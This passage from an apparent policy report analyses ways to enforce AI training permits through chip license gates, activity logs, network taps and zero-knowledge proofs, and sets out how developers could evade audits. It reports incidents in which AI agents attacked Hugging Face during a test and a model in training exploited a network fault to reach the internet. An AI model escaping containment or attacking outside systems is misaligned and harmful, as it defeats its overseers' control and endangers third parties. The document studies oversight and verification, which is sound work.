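Both designs also discard the remaining allowance when the chip loses power. If a chip restarts two days into a week-long license, the owner loses the other five days. Saving the allowance would require memory that an attacker could not reset to an earlier, higher value. Operators of large clusters regularly restart and replace chips, so the authority would need to provide some spare licenses, and every spare weakens the authority's ability to stop the cluster quickly.

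### Stopping the chip or slowing it down

Petrie's gates stop the chip completely when its license expires. In a January 2024 report, RAND researchers proposed a softer version called offline licensing. Under this scheme, according to Ansari, a chip with an expired license would fall to 1% of its normal computing performance. Its owner could still diagnose a fault or save data while waiting for a new license.

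Slowing chips to 1% of their normal speed would nearly stop most clusters. Fifty thousand slowed chips would do the work of 500 and need almost 16 years to reach 10^26 operations. But a million slowed chips would do the work of 10,000 and could finish in 289 days. Training a model this way would be extremely wasteful, but a regulator worried about the largest clusters might prefer a deeper slowdown or a full stop.

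Commercial software already uses this kind of slowdown. Nvidia's *Licensing* documentation describes it for virtual machines, which are separate computers that software creates on shared hardware. A virtual machine without a license runs at full capability for 20 minutes, then drops to an idle level of computing performance. Full capability returns as soon as it obtains a license. Nvidia enforces this in software, so the example shows that a slowdown can work in ordinary business use, but not that it would resist a determined attacker.

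When a license expires, FlexHEG's guarantee processor could instead switch to a basic set of permitted work, such as any computation on a small cluster or the use of an approved model with particular safeguards. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights for chip owners, because the authority could not take these uses away by withholding a license. Chips that only serve approved models might then never need an operating license. But if owners can rely on the basic rules forever, nobody can force them to accept a correction when a loophole appears or an approved model turns out to be dangerous.

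### Intel's experience with chips that need a license

Intel has sold processors with some of the functions of a license gate. Its Intel On Demand program let customers pay to activate accelerators (circuits for special tasks such as data analysis) already inside its Xeon server processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, customers could pay once for permanent use or buy a license based on usage. The usage-based option resembles an allowance. Ansari reports that RAND compared offline licensing to Intel On Demand.

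Intel appears to have ended its pay-to-unlock program. Tom's Hardware, citing Phoronix, reports that Intel archived the program's public code in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the program covered the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon processors but not Xeon 6. Ansari's April 2026 review still describes the program as commercially viable.

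TechRadar found little public explanation from Intel for ending the program, so the likely reasons are those reported in the trade press. Customers complained that they were paying twice for circuits they already owned. TechPowerUp's *Intel Kills Pay-to-Use "Software Defined Silicon" Initiative* adds that the program never became widely popular and made little sense to the largest cloud companies. These accounts suggest weak demand rather than a failure of the licensing technology.

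Intel's program is evidence that a major manufacturer can build license checks into server processors and sell them. It's a poor test of a license gate's security, because customers without a license lost only some extra features. A company that lost the use of its whole cluster would have a much stronger reason to attack the check. The commercial lesson is also limited, because Intel's program was optional and a permit law would have to make the gate compulsory. The cloud companies that saw no value in Intel's program would be among the first to need licenses.

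### Licensing a chip or licensing a run

The firmware gate and the security blocks both license chips, but neither can detect what a chip is computing. This matters when a company has both lawful work and a reason to cheat, because it could use chips licensed for the lawful work to run training it has no permit for.

A company with no training permit might use 50,000 of the example chips to answer users' questions. It would need regular licenses to keep this lawful service running. If it secretly used the chips for training instead, it could reach 10^26 operations in 58 days. If each license lasted a week, the authority would renew them about eight times during the run, and the requests would not reveal the change. Only an inspection, a declaration or an activity log could give the authority grounds to refuse a renewal.

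The authority could avoid this by denying licenses to every company without a training permit, but that would also shut down services that need no permit. O'Gara and colleagues discuss licensing whole chips as an option if the risks of AI come to warrant it, or for dealing with less trusted actors. A license for a particular run would suit an ordinary permit rule better.

Licenses might allow computation only on specific model weights or approved workloads, but Petrie leaves this for future work. FlexHEG could require an authority's signature on one specific training run, though its designers have only outlined the idea. Such a license would probably need an identifier for the run, a limit on total operations, an expiry date, and some way to recognize the model.

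Recognizing the model is difficult because training keeps changing it. The license could include a hash of the starting weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, but the weights would no longer match it after the first training step. The guarantee processors would need to connect each new version to the licensed starting weights. They could do this with FlexHEG's proposed receipts, which are signed records of the running count of operations and details of the data used. The chips could then continue training only from weights with the right history, and only until the operation count reached the permit's limit.

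With such a license, a developer permitted to use 2 × 10^26 operations could not continue to 5 × 10^26 or use the same permission to train a second model. Its other chips could keep serving customers without a license, so if the authority withdrew permission, the training run would stop but the rest of the business could continue.

A license can also be too specific. Developers fix errors in their code, change the mix of data and replace broken chips during a run, and a license that covered every detail would stop the training at each change. The regulator would have to decide which details matter to the permit. For instance, it might set the starting weights and the total number of operations but let the developer change the code.

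Some proposals would also require several parties to approve each large run. Ansari calls this speculative because no prototype exists and nobody has settled what should happen if one party doesn't respond. A national regulator could avoid that problem by starting with a single authority.

Even a license for a single run depends on what counts as one model. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a system made of several neural networks, each handling certain kinds of input. A developer could train the networks separately, each below the threshold, and combine them afterwards. The chips could not easily detect that the networks belonged together, though using smaller networks should limit what the combined system can do. To detect this kind of evasion, Petrie and colleagues suggest that developers report basic information about their training runs, including the intended use of each model,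 and that regulators look for large numbers of similar runs at the same time.

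## How an activity log and its audit work

An auditor uses activity logs to check whether the chips did any large training that the developer never declared, and whether the declared runs took place as described. Both checks require matching records from individual chips with the developer's account of each run. Shavit (2023) worked out the most complete method for doing this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model whose training took about 6 × 10^23 operations.

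### Fingerprints on the chip

The weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide them among many chips. Each training step changes every chip's share. At any moment, a chip's memory therefore contains an up-to-date product of the run, which Shavit uses as evidence:

1. At a random moment, the firmware briefly halts the chip and copies the part of its memory that contains weights.
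2. The firmware computes a hash of this copy, or snapshot.
3. It stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash with its device key, sends it to a server that the auditor trusts, and waits for a receipt before resuming work.
4. The full snapshot goes into the developer's own storage. The auditor can ask for it later, and the developer cannot substitute other data because the hash would not match.

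Chips have to take snapshots at random times, because a developer who knew the schedule could load false weights just before each one. In Shavit's examples, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. More frequent snapshots would make detection easier, but each one pauses the chip, which can hold up all the others in the run.

The firmware also has to find the weights, which different training programs keep in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests saving the program's compiled code with the snapshot and locating the weights afterwards. A harder problem is that the same chips do other work, such as climate modeling. In 2023 he saw no straightforward way to distinguish this from training, so some chips would have to be exempt from the audit. The classifiers described earlier might now reduce the number of exemptions.

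### The training transcript

A hash of one chip's weights does not show which run produced them, so Shavit requires the developer to keep a transcript of each run, with the settings, the training data in order, and periodic copies of the whole model, called checkpoints. Repeating the same steps on the same data leads to nearly the same weights, so a true transcript should lead to the snapshot on the chip and a false one should not.

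Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the auditor checks only some pairs of neighboring checkpoints. For each pair, the auditor starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps in between, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The comparison has to allow for small differences caused by hardware noise. Shavit takes this procedure from proof of learning, a method for showing who trained a model that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021.

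To protect trade secrets, the developer at first hands over only hashes of the transcript. The audit takes place on a neutral cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the real data there, and the cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and reports a pass or a fail. It can also check whether the run complied with its permit, for example by adding up the operations.

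Nobody had a secure version of this check when Shavit wrote. Researchers had already fooled proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues designed for use against impostors. Unlike an impostor, a developer under audit knows the true transcript, and it may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the training itself cost. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that the auditor can reproduce, so that a developer cannot present one long run as several short ones. The developer would also commit to its settings and data at the start, before anyone knows when the snapshots will occur. That commitment is difficult in reinforcement learning, where training generates much of the data.

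### How many chips to inspect

An inspector confirms a chip's serial number, reads its hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The inspector can visit the data center, or the owner can remove the storage and send the servers to a neutral site. Shavit wants physical inspections because most attacks on signed firmware leave damage that is hard to hide.

Suppose that 5% of an owner's chips took part in an undeclared run. A randomly chosen chip has a 95% chance of being one of the others. The chance that 90 random choices include at least one chip from the run is

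1 − 0.95^90 ≈ 0.99

The result depends on the share of chips in the run and hardly at all on how many chips the owner has.

| Share of the owner's chips in the run | Inspections for a 99% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 20% | 21 |
| 50% | 7 |

Large runs are therefore the easiest to find. A 29-day run to 10^26 operations uses 100,000 chips. That is 5% of the chips of an owner with two million, but half the chips of an owner with 200,000, in which case seven inspections would be enough to find the run.

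The calculation assumes that the logs are intact, that the register lists every chip, and that the auditor chooses at random from the whole list. It also assumes that each chip in the run took at least one snapshot. At Shavit's rate, about 5.5% of the chips would take none in 29 days, which raises the number of inspections from 90 to 96.

Shavit calculates that, for an owner of 100,000 H100 chips, an auditor would need about 60 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations within a month of its end. He assumes that the developer uses only about 4,000 chips and trains for a whole year. He finds that using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because each chip then goes through more rounds of inspection.

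His figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the threshold. A snapshot from before the run crosses the threshold does not prove that the developer exceeded the legal limit, since the developer could have stopped training at that point. To have the same chance of catching runs that only just exceed 10^26 operations, a regulator would have to base the calculation on half that number, which would roughly double the number of inspections.

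The list of chips would begin at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Shavit proposes that governments record each plant's output and hold every later holder responsible for missing chips until the final owner is registered. Owners would then report sales and damage. Tracking chips from the factory would miss the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that manufacturers had already sold by 2023. Many of these lacked the necessary security features, and some were in places unknown to any government.

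Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could look for runs of 10^25 operations among ten million chips worldwide, if each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate covers examining chips but not checking transcripts, which could easily be the larger task.

### Logging in FlexHEG

Petrie and Aarne include Shavit's snapshots among the options for their FlexHEG hardware, as "transparent logging". The auditor would receive the full snapshots, along with the code and data that show how each one led to the next. This is simpler to build than an automatic check, but it exposes the developer's methods. The audit could also take skilled engineers a long time, especially if every developer builds its models differently. Petrie and Aarne suggest limiting the exposure by leaving the logs with the developer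 unless an incident occurs, as with an aircraft's black box, or by giving the regulator access only after a delay, when the secrets would be less valuable.

A more detailed log would record every operation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would produce about 10 kilobytes per second per chip, or 25 gigabytes over a 29-day run. For 100,000 chips the total would be 2.5 petabytes, so the chips would have to share the work of analyzing it. The guarantee processor would repeat randomly chosen parts of the calculation to confirm that the log was accurate. Petrie and colleagues add that logs of data sent between chips could support a claim that a model's weights had never left a particular group of machines.

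Petrie and Aarne's rough target is for FlexHEG to raise costs by no more than 1–2%, or 5% where regulation requires it. They estimate that chips with the hardware built in would replace older ones in frontier training 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work.

### Network taps

A working draft from 2026, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, proposes recording the traffic on network cables, which would work with chips already in use. The design is for an agreement between rival states, so it takes more precautions than a domestic regulator would probably need. It relies on taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. Some industries already use them. Deutsche Börse, for example, captures and timestamps the traffic of its Frankfurt exchange with 60 such devices. For AI servers, the system would work as follows:

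1. A tap computes hashes of everything that enters or leaves a group of servers and sends only the hashes to the auditor.
2. The developer keeps the data and a list showing which traffic belonged to which job.
3. The auditor later picks some of the hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching data.
4. Isolated computers inside the developer's building check the data against the hashes and repeat the job.
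5. A short verdict leaves the building if separate machines, trusted by the developer, the auditor and a third party, all reach the same result.

The developer cannot rewrite the record after learning what the auditor has chosen, because the auditor already has the hashes. If the developer cannot produce the matching data, it fails the check. If the repeated job gives a different result, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, so someone has to investigate. The draft calculates that 3,000 checks without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.1% of the jobs were falsely declared.

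The draft's worked example is a user's request to a finished model. Training is harder to record because the chips exchange far more data with each other, and a tap on the outer cable misses this traffic. The auditor would have to enclose the whole training cluster or tap the fast links inside it, probably recording only random samples. Engineers don't yet know whether simple optical splitters work reliably at the speed of those links.

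The draft's readers raised two objections that apply to most kinds of log. One reader argued that repeating a job exactly requires every part of the software to behave identically each time, and that few large systems could guarantee this. The author replied that much of the software for running finished models already does. The reader accepted this but maintained that training is harder. The second objection was that if the AI programs reviewing the evidence raised many false alarms, auditors might learn to ignore the alarms and miss a developer who was cheating. The author acknowledges this problem but leaves the procedure for investigating alarms to later work.

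### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could let a developer convince an auditor that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or the model, which would remove the need for a neutral cluster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning that changes only a small added part of the model as the natural starting point for proofs of training. Even these proofs are slow. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that one existing system takes about 250 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion parameters. A frontier run has millions of steps and a much larger model.

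Their 2026 proposal requires proof of only part of the run. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the data and the initial weights. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and taps record the traffic between servers. The auditor then picks a step, and the developer repeats it on ordinary chips and proves that a random sample of the resulting numbers is correct. If 1% of the numbers were wrong, the probability that a sample of 4,605 would miss them all is about 10^-20. The calculation is the same as for chip inspections, but with a much larger sample.

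The proof could also include a running total of operations and a limit the developer declared at the start. The developer could not produce a valid proof for any step beyond that limit. This would suit a training permit, since the auditor could confirm compliance without seeing the model.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the added cost at 2–10% of a $100 million training run. Most of it comes from making the chips perform their operations in a fixed order, so that a repeated step gives exactly the same result. The estimate is based on tests with a seven-billion-parameter model on eight chips, where the fixed order slowed training by 1.6–8.2%. Some cases are much worse. For one common way of dividing a model among chips, the available fixed-order settings lose 64–89% of the network bandwidth. The added cost could therefore exceed 10% until someone writes better software for these cases.

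Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their proposal to produce a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, and they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is to prove backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust each parameter, for a model with at least a million parameters. They write that nobody has demonstrated this, presumably meaning in the arithmetic that the chips use, since they cite proofs for larger models in a simplified arithmetic. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs across several data centers, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

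| Design | What the record contains | Added cost | Main part still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's snapshots | Hashes of weights, supported by a transcript | No overall estimate | A secure check of the transcript |
| FlexHEG logging | Snapshots, and possibly every operation | Target of 1–2%, or 5% under regulation | The sealed hardware |
| Network taps | Hashes of traffic into and out of a group of servers | Goal of under 10%, ideally under 1% | Proven taps for training traffic |
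| Zero-knowledge proofs | Hashes of intermediate results and network traffic | Estimate of 2–10% | A proof of backpropagation at useful scale |

The percentages are hard to compare. The figure for taps is a share of the cost of the monitored hardware, while the figure for zero-knowledge proofs is a share of the training budget and leaves out the cost of producing the proofs. Only the last figure is based even partly on measurements. None of the designs can detect a run on chips that have neither logging hardware nor a tap, so all of them still need a complete register.

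### Nvidia's monitoring software

The closest product in commercial use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA (2026) introduced it on May 11 as a tool for monitoring and optimizing large groups of chips, and its documentation describes continuous health monitoring and detection of early signs of failure. A program on the customer's servers sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* lists how busy the chips are, their memory bandwidth, power use and temperature, memory errors, and the condition of the links between chips. The service can also verify that the chips run approved firmware. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service also records the chips' location, that customers install and manage the program themselves, and that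 Nvidia cannot use it to disable a chip.

The software was optional at launch, but Nvidia now requires it for some customers because of export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must enroll to become official Nvidia partners. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia extended the requirement to all foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips by then. Nvidia gave no date for the new rule to take effect. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* says operators will use the data in audits by the US export-control agency. Neither report mentions a similar duty for developers in the United States.

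An auditor could use these measurements to estimate chip-hours and, with a classifier, to look for training. But they fall well short of the activity log that Shavit describes. The published lists include no hashes of weights and nothing that links a chip to a particular run. An owner could also hide activity by leaving the program off some of its servers. Nvidia, not a regulator, receives the data.

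### How a log can fail

An honest chip can have an empty log. If chips record one snapshot every ten days on average, about 5% of honest chips would have none in a 30-day period, so an auditor who inspected 90 of them should expect four or five empty logs. Thirty empty logs would be strong evidence of a fault or tampering. The chance of an honest chip having no snapshot for 90 days would be about 1 in 8,000. Records can also be missing on the developer's side, when the chip holds a snapshot's hash but the developer cannot produce the snapshot. Because disks fail, a permit rule would have to state how long developers must keep their copies and how much loss is allowed.

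An audit that samples chips from the register cannot detect unregistered ones. If 5,000 chips are missing from the register, an auditor could inspect every registered chip and find nothing wrong. The auditor would need other evidence, such as a factory having made more chips than the register lists, or a building using more electricity than its listed chips need. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an operator with FlexHEG chips could prove that all the chips it bought for a data center are connected there, which would help to rule out a hidden second site.

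If the developer gives a false transcript and the check is secure, the repeated segments should fail to reproduce the snapshot. A developer might instead declare its training chips exempt, for example by claiming that they run climate models. The auditor would then have no snapshots to compare and would depend on measurements of power or network traffic to detect the lie.

An audit could leak a developer's trade secrets, and the developer might not notice until a rival used its methods, if it noticed at all. Isolated computers reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. The network-tap draft notes that an auditor's machine could reveal one bit of information each time it deliberately gave a wrong answer, and proposes an investigation once faults exceed a set limit. A domestic regulator might accept a simpler arrangement, such as having the independent auditors that Illinois will require from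 2028 also examine transcripts, under a duty of confidentiality.

**An auditor without staff** is the easiest failure to overlook, because the chips keep logging, the developers keep filing declarations, and an absence of findings looks like perfect compliance. Only figures on the auditor's own work would reveal it, such as the number of chips inspected and the number of alarms still unresolved. An inspector who examines 1,000 chips a year could check 90 chips at each of eleven companies once, or 90 chips at a single company about once a month. AI could eventually take over some of the checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that within one to four years, AI systems could examine sensitive material and release only a harmless conclusion, but they would first need better protection against manipulation.

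### How audit frequency sets the delay

Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips for an undeclared 29-day run that starts at a random time, and that each audit detects the run if it has begun.

| | Audit every 30 days | Audit every 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an audit falls during the run | 97% | 8% |
| Average time from the start of the run to the audit | 15 days | 6 months |
| Longest time from the end of the run to the audit | 1 day | 11 months |

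A developer that knows the audit dates can avoid an audit during the run by starting just after one. The monthly auditor would then arrive a day after the model was finished, and the yearly auditor eleven months after. Unpredictable visits would prevent such timing. If they averaged one every 30 days, there would be a 62% chance of at least one visit during the run, whenever the developer started. The disadvantage is that about one in twenty intervals between visits would exceed 90 days.

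An early audit would also have less evidence to find. Five days into the run, only 39% of the participating chips would have taken a snapshot. If the participating chips were 5% of the owner's total, a sample of 90 chips would have an 83% chance of including a snapshot from the run, instead of 99%. Halfway through, the run would have reached only 5 × 10^25 operations. The auditor could prove that the developer had trained without a declaration, but not that the run had passed the threshold. A permit rule that relies on logs should therefore make undeclared training on this scale an offense in itself.

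The auditor then needs time to request the transcript, repeat parts of the training and hear the developer's explanation. If that took 60 days, the auditor would on average reach a finding 46 days after the model was complete, even with monthly audits. Larger clusters make the problem worse. A million chips would finish the same run in 2.9 days, and a monthly audit would fall within about one in ten such runs.

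Regulators could shorten the delay by having the chips send in their hashes immediately, which Shavit's design allows. A run on 100,000 chips would produce about 10,000 hashes a day. If developers had to match each hash to a declared run within a week, regulators would discover an undeclared run in its second week, long before an inspector visited. Shavit thinks remote reporting might be enough to deter most developers. Inspectors would still have to look for owners who had tampered with their chips, and the delay in catching them would still depend on how often inspectors visited.

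## What is gained by stopping a run before it starts

The main argument for a license gate is that some harms cannot be undone. According to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, penalties after a violation may not be enough alone, because an AI catastrophe could make any later enforcement moot. The memo also argues that as long as a developer suspects its rivals can break the rules, it will care most about who releases powerful systems first. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already argued more broadly that "we can't just be reactive" given the possibility of existential risk, and it named nuclear energy and synthetic biology as technologies with the same property.

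This argument favors a gate over a log only if an unpermitted run could cause irreparable harm before an auditor or court can step in. If the harm would come later, a log followed by an order to stop could protect the public just as well.

### Prior regulation and later liability

Economists have long compared rules that apply before an accident with lawsuits that follow one. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984) lists four factors that should determine the choice between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

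Liability leaves a company to decide how much care to take, which makes sense if the company understands the risk better than officials do. Frontier developers know more about their own models, and the shortage of expertise in government that Smith describes counts against a permit rule. But each developer sees only its own work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A regulator with access to all the labs could compare them. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would place evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies. Such evaluators would narrow the gap in knowledge between officials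 and developers.

Stopping a dangerous run before it starts matters more when the company could not pay for the damage, because liability then gives it too little reason to take precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. On average it saves society $10 billion. A company that could pay at most $81 billion, the amount Anthropic raised in its stock-market debut, would save only $0.81 billion in expected damages, so it would have no financial reason to take the precaution. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi applies the same test to accidents during training. He would accept some damage if it stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay, but he sees unbounded damage as very different.

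A developer may also never face a lawsuit. The victim of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attackers used, especially if they had a stolen or freely downloadable copy. Training logs would be of little help to the victim, because they record how a model was trained and not how people later used it.

*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) argues that liability is ordinarily cheaper to enforce than regulation, because courts act only after someone suffers harm, whereas a regulator has to check compliance whether or not harm occurs. With few frontier developers to supervise, the public expense might be modest, but delay is also a drawback. Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, said that a central agency would put "sand in the gears" and that President Trump would never create one, according to a press report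 quoted by thezvi in *AI #176 Part 2*. According to the same report, the White House was using emergency powers to stall the most advanced models, so developers already faced delays without a formal procedure.

Companies may be unable to pay for the worst AI harms and may escape being sued for them, which makes a strong case for setting rules in advance, though the regulator's lack of knowledge weakens that case. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Amodei's proposal uses both. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied with the new safety rules.

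Shavell's factors support requiring a permit, but they don't determine how to enforce it. A developer who trains without permission breaks the law under either a gate or a log, even if nobody is hurt. But with a log, the regulator still relies on punishment afterwards, so the size of the penalty and the developer's chance of escaping it matter again.

### Whether a fine would deter an unpermitted run

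Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of €50 billion, the fine for training without a permit is 3% of turnover, and the chance of detection is 50%. The expected penalty is

0.5 × 0.03 × €50 billion = €0.75 billion

If skipping the permit is worth more than €0.75 billion to the developer, breaking the law pays.

The 3% rate is the EU AI Act's upper limit for most fines on providers of general-purpose models. Those fines are for breaching other duties, such as notifying the Commission and supplying documents. New York's penalty for a missing disclosure statement is far smaller, at $1,000 a day, which would come to $93,000 over the 93-day run in the earlier example.

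The value of skipping a permit depends on how long the developer would otherwise wait. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For the developer in the example, six weeks of turnover is about €5.8 billion. If waiting that long for a permit cost it 13% of that sum in profits, the loss would equal the expected penalty. Delay may not always be so costly, at least in investors' eyes. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the postponement. A developer that expected to be refused a permit would have much more to gain from training in secret than one that expected only a wait.

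Raising the fine soon becomes impractical. To deter a gain of €10 billion at the same chance of detection, the fine would have to reach €20 billion, or 40% of turnover. It would be more effective to make the developer delete the model, so that it profits only if it escapes detection. If p is the chance of detection, F the fine and G the gain from breaking the law, a breach then pays only when

(1 − p) × G > p × F

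With a fine of €1.5 billion, the developer needs at least the following gain for a breach to pay:

| Chance of detection | If it keeps the model | If it must delete the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €0.15 billion | €0.17 billion |
| 50% | €0.75 billion | €1.5 billion |
| 90% | €1.35 billion | €13.5 billion |
| 99% | €1.49 billion | €148.5 billion |

Deleting the model adds little deterrence when detection is unlikely and a great deal when detection is nearly certain. A regulator that relies on logs should therefore spend on audits and seek the power to take models away. The table leaves out the money spent on training, which the developer would also lose, but it assumes that auditors find the model before it has earned anything or been copied. Companies also fear prosecution and bad publicity, so many would obey even when they could expect to profit from a breach.

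A developer that expected its model to transform whole industries might value it at more than €148.5 billion. No realistic fine would deter that developer. A license gate could still stop the training run, provided it withstood the attacks the developer would be willing to fund for so large a gain.

### Harm during training, at internal use, at release and after copying

The time at which harm arises decides how much a gate adds to a log.

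| When the harm arises | Example | Whether a regulator using logs could still prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | A model breaks out of its isolated computers | Only by stopping the run or test first |
| Internal use | The developer uses the model to build a stronger one | Yes, if the audit finishes before that use begins |
| Release | Customers use the model for attacks | Yes, by blocking the release |
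| After someone copies the weights | Criminals run a stolen copy | No |

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 belong in the first row. In July, during a test, its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 20, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published between the two incidents, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities.

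The two incidents show that harm can start before release, but a license gate probably wouldn't have prevented either. OpenAI is the kind of developer that would have applied for a permit, and its chips would then have held valid licenses. The July attack happened during a test, which uses a model without training it, so a gate on training runs wouldn't have covered it. The incidents are a better argument for permit conditions on how developers isolate and monitor their models.

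Current rules are less focused on what happens inside a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the Californian and European rules, covers models that OpenAI has released and only some risks from internal use. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days. A mandatory 60-day wait would often give even the slow audit described earlier time to finish, since it ends on average 46 days after a run. But a developer that had trained without a permit might also ignore the wait.

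Activity logs are most useful when the harm would come from a model's release, because they can be checked after training and before the model is released. Smith describes a system in which developers need permission only to deploy a model, but receive it only if they trained the model safely. Activity logs would supply some of the evidence for that decision. A developer could train without permission, but would lose the revenue from customers if it were then refused permission to deploy.

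Once copies of a model's weights are circulating, neither license gates nor activity logs can recall them. Anyone can download and modify an openly released model, and a thief can keep a stolen copy offline. A gate helps only if it stops the training that would produce the weights. The FlexHEG memo also suggests encrypting weights so that they work only on particular chips with the same security hardware. This would protect lawful models from theft too, which blocking training cannot do.

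### How much a regulator can know before training

A gate checks whether the regulator gave permission, so its value depends on the regulator's judgment. Before training, there is no working model to test. Smith adds that methods for evaluating AI systems are still at an early stage, and that even leading developers discover new abilities and safety problems after training and deploying a model. A regulator deciding in advance could easily approve a dangerous run or refuse a harmless one.

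Several recent proposals depend on facts that emerge only during or after training. Amodei wants authorities to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass set levels of capability without corresponding improvements in safety. OpenAI's proposal would also attach safety requirements to levels of capability, measured mainly by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. A developer can forecast this score but can measure it only once it has a working model. These rules would therefore apply partway through development, when a developer wants to continue, rather than before the first training step.

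Smaller runs can provide some evidence in advance. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models to study their behavior and test its safeguards. A regulator could ask for similar results with a permit application, though these would not reveal an ability that appears only in the larger model.

A staged permit would deal with this better than a single decision, and it would suit the schedule many developers already have. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers' policies typically call for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment, and state when the developer should halt. With a license gate, the regulator could divide the permitted run of 2 × 10^26 operations into four licenses of 5 × 10^25 each. On 50,000 chips, each license would last about 23 days, and the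 regulator would issue the next one after seeing the test results. With logs, the developer would be legally required to stop and wait at the same points, and auditors would check later whether it had.

Even a staged permit would miss some changes in risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning sometimes let the company improve its models without a major new training run. A permit rule based on training compute might not require a new decision after such an improvement, whichever design enforces it.

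### Safety cases as a permit condition

A regulator that cannot test a finished model can still examine the plan for training it. Other industries use safety cases for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends them to development, including training and fine-tuning.

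On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation as a requirement before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said that the company already prepares explicit safety cases before such runs if it expects them to raise capability significantly (Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman concerned about artificial intelligence taking control over humans* quotes his post). From the guidelines, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them, a reviewer could examine:

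- **The training tasks.** People and AI agents would check the data for flaws, so that a model does not earn rewards by cheating.
- **Containment.** Earlier versions of the model would try to break out of the isolated computers, and engineers would close the gaps they found.
- **Monitoring.** A live system would look for misbehavior, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs.
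- **Records.** The developer would keep transcripts of what the AI agents did in storage that nobody can overwrite.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines would also have another team member write a dissent looking for flaws in the document's argument, and the training team would have to answer it. Each reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to verify the claims, and the developer would need a plan for pausing the run if a new discovery undermined the argument.

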